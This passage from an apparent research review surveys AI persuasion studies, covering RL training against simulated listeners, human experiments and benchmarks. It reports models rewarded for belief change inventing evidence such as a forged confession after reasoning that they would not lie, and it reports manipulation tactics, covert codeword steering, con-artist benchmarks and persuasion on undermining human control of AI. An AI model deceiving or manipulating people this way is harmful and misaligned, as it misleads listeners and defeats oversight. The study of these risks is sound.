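The reward depends only on where the listener's belief starts and ends. Suppose one prosecutor sticks to the evidence and moves the listener's belief from 0.10 to 0.82, while another forges a confession and moves it from 0.10 to 0.96. The honest prosecutor scores 0.72 and the dishonest one 0.86, so RL would teach the model to forge confessions more often.

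Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations from the two models under various instructions to see which tactics the reward encouraged. They adjusted for the strength of each case and for differences between models and instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the listener what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Logical argument was also associated with higher belief, so a model could score well honestly, but the reward did not favour honest tactics over dishonest ones. These are correlations, and a model may use several tactics together in its most effective speeches.

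The link between falsehood and success may also be specific to these simulated listeners, since the *Science* experiments found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones.

Apart from fabrication, the results depend on which tactics Wei and colleagues count as misaligned, their term for dishonest or coercive persuasion. They count 11 of 42 tactics as misaligned, and the average number of different misaligned tactics used in a game rose by more than 25%. The 31 tactics they accept include time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and playing to confirmation bias. Akbulut and colleagues would probably call some of these manipulation, so a model could do well on Wei and colleagues' measure and still be manipulative.

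### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues call a prosecutor's false claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence does not support it, and hallucination if the model fails to notice. To tell these apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models in two ways whether each was a true fact about the case. In one, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the same question, which the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

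If a model rejects a false claim that it made earlier, it could evidently have recognised the falsehood, whereas accepting the claim makes an honest mistake more plausible. The results point to a mixture of recognisable falsehoods and honest mistakes. Fabrications from later in training were more blatant and easier for any given version of the model to recognise. But models became worse with more training at recognising that the same set of claims was false. They also accepted more false claims in the role of prosecutor than outside it.

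Wei and colleagues interpret the worse performance in the role as hallucination under pressure. Alternatively, a model trained to win over a judge may keep up the lie when the judge asks about it. Asking the question outside the role is the cleaner test, but it cannot show whether the model represented a claim as false when it made it.

The invented confession in the sailor's case looks fairly deliberate. Before its second speech, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the case lacked direct proof, such as a confession, and then supplied one. It never described the confession as invented.

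### What reduced the dishonesty

Wei and colleagues first gave the models a list of permitted and forbidden tactics. They also fine-tuned some models on clean conversations, in which the checker had found no misaligned tactics. Both steps helped at first. For the 4B model, the list alone reduced misaligned tactics by 6.2%, and the list combined with fine-tuning on clean conversations by GPT-5.4-mini reduced them by 45.1%. But once RL began to reward belief shift alone, the models quickly returned to forbidden tactics. In one conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, just before it presented a letter that did not exist.

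Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each kind of misaligned tactic that the checker found. For example, if the penalty were 0.2 and the dishonest prosecutor from the earlier example used two kinds, its score would fall from 0.86 to 0.46, below the honest prosecutor's 0.72.

| Training with a penalty | Model | Misaligned tactics | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
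| List of tactics only | 4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| List of tactics only | 8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| List and clean conversations by GPT-5.4-mini | 4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| List and clean conversations by GPT-5.4-mini | 8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The combination in the last two rows gave the best trade-off between persuasion and honesty, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same game. Rewarding belief shift alone had raised the score more, by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. A trainer who cares only about persuasion would lose a large part of that gain by adding the penalty.

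The penalty reduced coercion, such as dictating the verdict, more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One reason may be that it is based on the number of kinds of tactic used, not the number of falsehoods, so a prosecutor who invents six witnesses is penalized no more than one who invents a single witness.

Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at recognising false claims when asked, but surprisingly, they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Ignorance was apparently not the main problem, since a model that can recognise a falsehood will still use it if rewarded enough for doing so.

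These methods are useful to a company that wants an honest negotiator or sales assistant. They offer much less protection against someone who downloads a model and trains it for a covert campaign, because that person chooses the reward and can leave out the penalty. A developer also can't rely on clean conversations to keep a model honest after release, since their effect faded when Wei and colleagues trained on belief shift alone. The operator of a campaign might still want some penalty, because real people can catch a lie and stop listening.

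### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training can also affect how readily a model tries to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on arguments about harmless topics, after removing all deliberately deceptive arguments. They then presented the model with simulated users who doubted various claims. They no longer instructed it to persuade anyone, and used a language model to judge whether it tried to anyway.

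| Type of claim | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial topics | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

In one of the plainly harmful cases, a user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong. The original model agreed, but the fine-tuned model called the user's view deeply troubling and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

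The most likely explanation is that the model simply learned to take a side on any claim it is given, because each training example paired a claim with an argument about it. This could still cause problems for a developer who fine-tunes a model to sell shoes and never tests it on conspiracy theories.

The experiment measured attempts to persuade rather than their success, so it does not conflict with the *Science* result that SFT on persuasive conversations barely increased the persuasive effect. SFT might make a model more likely to attempt persuasion without making it more persuasive. The evidence is also limited, since the experiment used one model and one training collection, and no human checked the judge. The 4% figure could reflect only a few claims.

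### What moves a simulated listener but not a person

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested simulated listeners with a persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false. On average, this moved ordinary simulated listeners more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In a dialogue about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the listener's belief at 0.03, while repetition raised it from 0.03 to 0.92. A model trained against such a listener could score highly by learning to repeat itself.

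Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them step by step. Repetition ranked last among six persuaders against this listener, although it had ranked first or second against the ordinary ones. They call this sensitivity to the choice of listener a warning sign for anyone who wants to use simulators as a training objective. Their own listener is promising but not yet a proven substitute for people. A language model rated its behaviour about as human as real participants' behaviour, but the listener predicted real people's beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary listeners did.

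Most of these studies tested the trained model against a second listener, but this offers limited reassurance. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight language models judge which replies had succeeded on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and publicly mark the replies that do. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while guessing would be wrong about half the time. Some errors are unavoidable, since a person may never have read a reply that failed. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the people, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. They gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A model trained to persuade could exploit these shared tendencies and succeed against every model in the test, yet fail with people.

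Training against more varied listeners might make models more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues simulated decision-makers who depart from ideal reasoning in different ways, such as clinging to their first opinion. Small models that trained against a mixture of them changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that trained only against ideal reasoners, even when the final test was against GPT-5-mini, though that is also a language model and not a person.

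The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Before any training, Qwen3 4B moved its stubborn listener by 0.49, which would be 49 points on the 0–100 scale. That is almost twice as far as the most promising conversations in the *Science* experiments moved people who had initially disagreed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a listener who knows nothing about a case has more to learn from a speech than a voter who has thought about an issue for years. Still, 0.86 is not a reliable forecast of how much a trained model would change human opinion.

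The finding about incentives probably generalises better than the numbers. Whenever a listener tends to believe a claim and cannot check it, a reward for changing beliefs will favour making the claim, whether or not it is true. None of these RL studies tested its trained persuader on people, so they do not show how often this happens with human listeners. Moore and colleagues list such a test as future work.

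## Human studies of how persuasive and manipulative models are

AI companies and government institutes also test persuasion on people, mostly using commercial models not specifically trained to persuade. These studies show how much a model can persuade people without persuasion post-training, but not what that training adds. Some also measure things that the training experiments left out, such as whether people act on their new opinions and whether the model used manipulative tactics.

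### What the tests measure

Some tests compare the model with human persuaders, as well as with a neutral chat or a one-sided text. The human comparison shows what a campaign might gain by replacing its staff with AI, and it usually makes the model's advantage look smaller. In the largest comparison with experts, AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic, but less than 5 points more than elite debaters did.

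The strength of the evidence also depends on which outcome a study measures. Most studies ask for people's opinions immediately after the conversation, when some may give the answer they think the researchers want. An action that requires giving something up, such as donating money, is more convincing evidence of influence. A second survey months later shows whether the change lasted.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

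*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to focus on information, which had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

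The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue about, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

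| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average could hide a few people who are better than the AI. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. This method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, so it might miss an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everybody were exactly as good as the AI.

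For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table gives a smaller lead over the uncoached debaters because it pools three experiments.)

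Making the AI write shorter, slower replies worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held some AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available, which fits the earlier evidence on information density. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

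The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the reported increase implies that the debaters made only 4 or 5. The chat interface also put people at a disadvantage because, unlike a real campaign's staff, they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

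Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An operator who trains a model by reinforcement learning therefore has less reason to penalise dishonesty than if people usually noticed it.

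Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Lasting influence would probably take repeated conversations, and it is not known whether their effects add up.

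Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld almost all the conversations, as they did with the *Science* experiments. They again cite privacy, and add that somebody could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train persuasion models.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant gave to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves.

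Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was just over three times as large, although one version of the paper's abstract gives the figure as "nearly 3x". This ratio compares the increases, not the total donations. If people would have given an average of 40 pence after a neutral chat, the AI would collect about 61 pence per person and the canvassers about 47, so the AI would raise roughly 30% more money. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

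*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also found large effects on petition signing. Its 14,779 British participants could sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition, by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures count only people who completed every step.

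The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to sign the petition. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7 points. The correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

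A further analysis gives better evidence that the two effects are distinct. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition. The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, so a chatbot can mobilise supporters without changing anyone's mind.

This limits what we can conclude from the training experiments. The reward model in the *Science* study was trained to predict changes of opinion, so the 2 or 3 points it added might not bring in extra signatures or donations. Anyone who wanted those would probably have to train on records of what people did, and might gain little, because all eight strategies worked well without any training.

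### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Changes in donations and opinions show whether a model persuaded people, but not whether it used manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Efficacy is how much the model changes beliefs and behaviour, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, successful or not. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model, and DeepMind published some of the results in its safety-framework report on that model.

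Each participant discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. Afterwards they could act on their choice by signing a petition, giving up part of their bonus or asking to see an adviser. The funds, the supplements and the organisations collecting donations did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

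The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one version, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The comparison group read information cards that favoured one side.

A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal. The exact rates are uncertain because this model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched ordinary readers' judgments on only 57% of a set of borderline ones. Experts agreed with the model more than with those readers, but their agreement with the model was only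 slightly above chance.

Models manipulated simulated users far more often than real people. When a language model played the participant, the rate of manipulation was 64.5% if the persuading model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% if it was given only a goal. An evaluation without human participants could therefore greatly overstate how often a model manipulates people.

### Reading the odds ratios

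Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. Among people who initially disagreed with the side the policy cards favoured, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, so the odds were 174 ÷ 379 = 0.46. When the model had only a goal, 232 changed sides and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.46 = 1.83, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

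The share of people who changed sides rose from 31% to 46%, so they were about 45% more likely to do so, not 83% as the odds ratio of 1.83 might suggest. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common, so the table gives the shares for some of the main outcomes, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratios against cards (goal only; told to manipulate) |
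|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83; 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25; 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25; 1.25 |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05; 3.44 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38; 1.52 |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79; 1.42 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02; 1.16 |

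In the policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but no outcome changed significantly. In the health conversations, though, people switched supplements significantly more often when the model was told to manipulate them than when it was only given a goal. In the finance conversations, the instructions made people more likely to move further towards the fund they already preferred (49% compared with 42%). The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the cues caused these differences.

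People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because the listener was already resisting.

The eight cues do not include plain fabrication, the main form of dishonesty in the simulated Old Bailey trials. A model could invent a statistic and still score zero on this measure of propensity. Anyone using the test on a model post-trained to persuade would need to check its factual claims separately, especially if the training had rewarded only opinion change.

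The measure of petition signing also mixes opinion with action. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, and the study counted a signature only if it also served the model's goal. A model that changed more minds would therefore collect more counted signatures, even if it made nobody more willing to sign. The petition experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners are better evidence about action, because every participant could sign the petition that the model was promoting, whatever they thought of it.

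The model did worst on health. When it was given only a goal, people were less likely to become firmer in their initial preference than if they had just read the cards. This may be partly because the health cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. The researchers also suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made it repetitive and less engaging. If they are right, removing those safeguards could make the model more persuasive without any training aimed at persuasion.

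### The gap between India and the other two countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

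The comparisons measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much more often they did so after talking to Gemini than after reading the cards, so they don't show that Gemini was more persuasive in India. Participants in India may have been readier to donate or seek advice whatever they had read, and they discussed different policies and funds. The safer conclusion is that results from British and American volunteers, who supply most of the evidence on AI persuasion, may not apply elsewhere.

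### Voters, advertisements and phone calls

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and their preferences shifted more than they typically do after traditional video advertisements. The effect was larger on a less partisan issue, a legalisation measure. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the model argued for the measure, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

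A model evidently does not need to hide its purpose or get every fact right to persuade people. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that most of the models' claims were accurate, but that those supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate in every country and for every model.

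*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. The differences between companies' models are another reason not to generalize from one model to all AI.

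An earlier review seems to contradict these results, but we can infer little from its average about current models in conversation, for which the newer and much larger experiments are better evidence. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Seven of its 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and five of those seven used models from the GPT-3 family. The individual results also varied widely.

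Nearly all of this research uses text. One exception is a *PNAS* study described in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026). AI agents telephoned about 4,300 American adults and argued with them about spending on defence or on aid to the poor. Male- and female-sounding voices were about equally persuasive overall, although *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, reports a penalty for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment was designed to compare voices, so it is weaker evidence on whether a call persuades better than a text chat.

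### Paid volunteers and unmodified models

Participants in these experiments were volunteers, usually paid, and the researchers assigned their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never volunteer may respond differently. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

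The choice of models matters just as much for open-weight AI. The experts and DeepMind's participants faced only commercial models without persuasion post-training, so the closest available comparison is between studies. In the *Science* experiments, the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9. The elite debaters' effect was 8.3 points, measured on the same kind of scale and relative to the same kind of neutral chat. A small model with a good reward model might be about as persuasive as a champion debater communicating by text. This comparison is rough because the issues and the length of the conversations differed, and the reward model was closed.

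A covert influence campaign is more likely to employ ordinary workers than champion debaters, though, and ordinary workers moved people by only 4.7 points. By the same rough comparison, the small Llama model could match them without any persuasion post-training. The training may matter less to such a campaign than the low cost of running the model and the lack of a provider who could stop it.

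## Automated benchmarks of persuasion

Experiments on people take thousands of paid conversations, so developers often use automated benchmarks to compare many models or check a new one before release. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and calculates a score, usually with a second language model as listener or judge. It can also cover requests that would be unethical to try on people, such as arguing for terrorism. But rankings of models differ so much between benchmarks that a score means little unless the reader knows what the model had to do.

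### What the main designs measure

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published benchmarks on the same models. In the simplest, the model rewrites a human-written text to sound more persuasive. A small scoring model, trained on people's judgments of which of two texts is more persuasive, then compares the rewrite with the original. This benchmark measures how persuasive a text looks, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

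Other benchmarks measure changes in stance. In one, the tested model and a simulated listener exchange seven messages about a social or political claim, and the listener rates its support for the claim from 1 to 5 before and after the exchange. The score is the change divided by the largest change possible. For example, a listener who starts at 2 can rise by at most 3 points, so a move to 4 scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

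In OpenAI's MakeMePay benchmark, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model, which plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. The top model differs depending on whether payments or dollars are counted. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. The company's deep research model took the most money, 21% of the total available. If GPT-4.5 had received $3 every time it succeeded, it would have collected less than 2% of the total.

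In MakeMeSay, the tested model has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get another model to say it. It wins only if the other model says the word first and afterwards can't guess the codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o. Winning takes skill at steering a conversation covertly, but it doesn't require changing the other model's beliefs. For example, the tested model could chat about moving house until the other model said "crate".

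*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. It defines an attempt as any text apparently meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs or plans. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) has 600 topics, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts such as torture. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out opposed to the claim, and also judges whether each reply attempts to persuade. Another model identifies refusals, so the test can distinguish a refusal from a reply that engages with the user but does not argue for the claim.

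Three researchers labelled a sample of the replies, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the plainly harmful topics. The judge's ratings of an attempt's strength on a 100-point scale were close to guesses, so the test uses only a yes-or-no verdict. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, reports a total cost of about $16 for a single-turn run on three models.

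### Nine benchmarks and seven winners

Dementaviciute and colleagues tested fifteen models on nine benchmarks. Thirteen of the models were open-weight, and the full set ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the same simulated listener and the same judge wherever a benchmark needed one. Seven models came first on at least one benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

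The benchmarks use different units, such as dollars and win rates, so the researchers compared how they ranked the models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two tests rank four models like this:

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
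| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 60 = 0.2. Both tests rank the same model last but swap first and third place.

The real benchmarks agreed about this weakly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.25. Even the two most similar benchmarks reached only 0.73. The mean excludes one of the nine benchmarks because its results varied too much between runs, but including it gives 0.24.

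Random variation in the scores does not explain the disagreement. When the researchers split each of the other eight benchmarks into random halves, the halves gave very similar results, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of the fifteen models matters more, because another selection could plausibly have given an average anywhere from 0.00 to 0.50.

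The benchmarks agree mostly about weak models, since nearly all of them rank the smallest ones near the bottom. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five most advanced, which they accessed through the providers' services. A benchmark can probably distinguish a 3B model from a leading one, but these benchmarks are inconsistent about which leading model is the most persuasive.

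The choice of simulated listener seems to affect scores more than rankings. In the training experiments, switching the listener from Llama to Mistral raised one small model's score sixfold. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their listener with a Claude model on two benchmarks, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This check was limited to twenty items per benchmark, but it suggests that the task causes more of the disagreement than the listener does.

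*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found even less agreement between settings in how much models manipulate. It tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including bargaining, sales and a debate in which the model had to defend a falsehood. The mean rank correlation between pairs of the first five settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least as a seller. With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise, but four of the ten were negative, which would be unlikely if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate.

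The conditions that encouraged manipulation also varied with its type. The difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting facts, such as a product's defects, while instructions and incentives mattered more when it could gain by misstating its intentions or taking a manipulative action. Testing a model only with neutral instructions could therefore miss much of what it would do for an operator who permits or rewards manipulation.

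### Rational persuasion, manipulation and general capability

Dementaviciute and colleagues count a task as manipulative if the model can succeed only by manipulating the listener. The five rational-persuasion benchmarks correlated moderately with one another (a mean correlation of 0.56). The three reliable manipulation benchmarks were almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03) and with the rational-persuasion benchmarks (0.06).

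This split is plausible but tentative. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight benchmarks, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts. One benchmark also fits the split awkwardly. It counts as rational persuasion because the model has to win agreement to a harmless request, but it offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies for doing so.

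General capability explains part of the pattern. The researchers gave each model one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following, then averaged the two results. The table shows how this average correlates with the ranking on each persuasion benchmark.

| Task | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Shift an opinion on a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
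| Justify a choice between two arguments | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text | Rational | 0.58 |
| Get another model to say a codeword | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Win agreement to a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| Win a donation as a con artist | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| Make a listener accept a false claim | Manipulative | −0.57 |

Some correlation with general capability is expected, because a model has to follow a conversation to persuade anyone. But a correlation of 0.90 means the opinion benchmark ranks models almost as a test of general capability would. If a new model scores higher on it, the developer can't tell from that result alone whether the model's persuasiveness has changed. After the researchers controlled for capability in all the rankings, the mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

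### Ability and willingness

All nine benchmarks instruct the model to persuade, so the score depends on both whether it tries (willingness) and how well it persuades when it does (ability). Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero in their main analysis. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of this increase came from a few cases in which a model refused almost an entire benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every game of MakeMeSay.

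Models can also decline without saying so, which is harder to detect. In the false-claim benchmark, the model receives a factual question with a wrong answer and must write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. It does this for 120 questions, using 11 strategies for each, such as an appeal to authority. A simulated listener reads the paragraph and answers the question, and the model succeeds if the listener gives the wrong answer.

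GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If we assume that a correction never misleads the listener, its overall score would be roughly

share of paragraphs that argue as asked × success rate of those paragraphs = 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33

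A less able model that argued as asked in 88% of its paragraphs and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.88 × 0.63 = 0.55 and rank above GPT-5.6 Sol because it complied more often.

Across the whole group, too, models that declined more often scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). The share of paragraphs in which a model declined, openly or not, ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models tended to decline more, which explains the negative figure at the bottom of the table. Counting only paragraphs that supported the false claim raised the benchmark's mean agreement with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

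The 91% is still an imperfect measure of persuasive ability. GPT-5.6 Sol may have complied mainly when asked to argue for the claims that were easiest to defend. The listener, GPT-4.1-mini, may also have based its answers partly on whatever text it was given, which would inflate every model's success rate.

A score that includes refusals reasonably describes what users can get from a model that stays on its developer's servers, as long as the refusals hold. For an open-weight model, such a score can be badly misleading, because anyone can train a copy to stop refusing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored low on MakeMePay because it refused to play a con artist in nearly every round, so its score doesn't show how much money a modified copy could win. A low score is better evidence of low ability when the model attempts the task and fails, although persuasion post-training might still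 raise the score.

Models' willingness to comply also varies sharply between requests that seem equally harmful. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with 100 plainly harmful acts, but tried to persuade a simulated user to commit such acts in 59 of 100 cases when instructed to. Fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o then removed nearly all of its remaining refusals. In March 2026, Inspect Evals found that GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion on 10% of the plainly harmful topics, 98% of the topics about undermining human control of AI, and all of the conspiracy theories.

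A new release can make a company's models more or less willing to attempt persuasion. The safety organisation FAR.AI, where several of the test's creators work, told the companies about the first results. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later found that GPT and Claude models made almost no attempts on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

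A developer can measure a model's ability to persuade separately from its refusals by testing a version without refusal training. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test in which people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages. The version of o1 without refusal training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The released version has no result because it refused the task. For a model with open weights, a result from the version without refusal training would be much more useful, because it is closer to what a modified copy could do.

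### Tactics and quality of argument

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated thirteen models on fifteen manipulation strategies across 1,000 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a product or a career. In each scenario, the tested model advises a user played by GPT-4o. The tested model is given a description of the user's weaknesses and a goal that it must not mention. A judge model reads the conversation and the reasoning the tested model wrote before each reply, then scores each strategy from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

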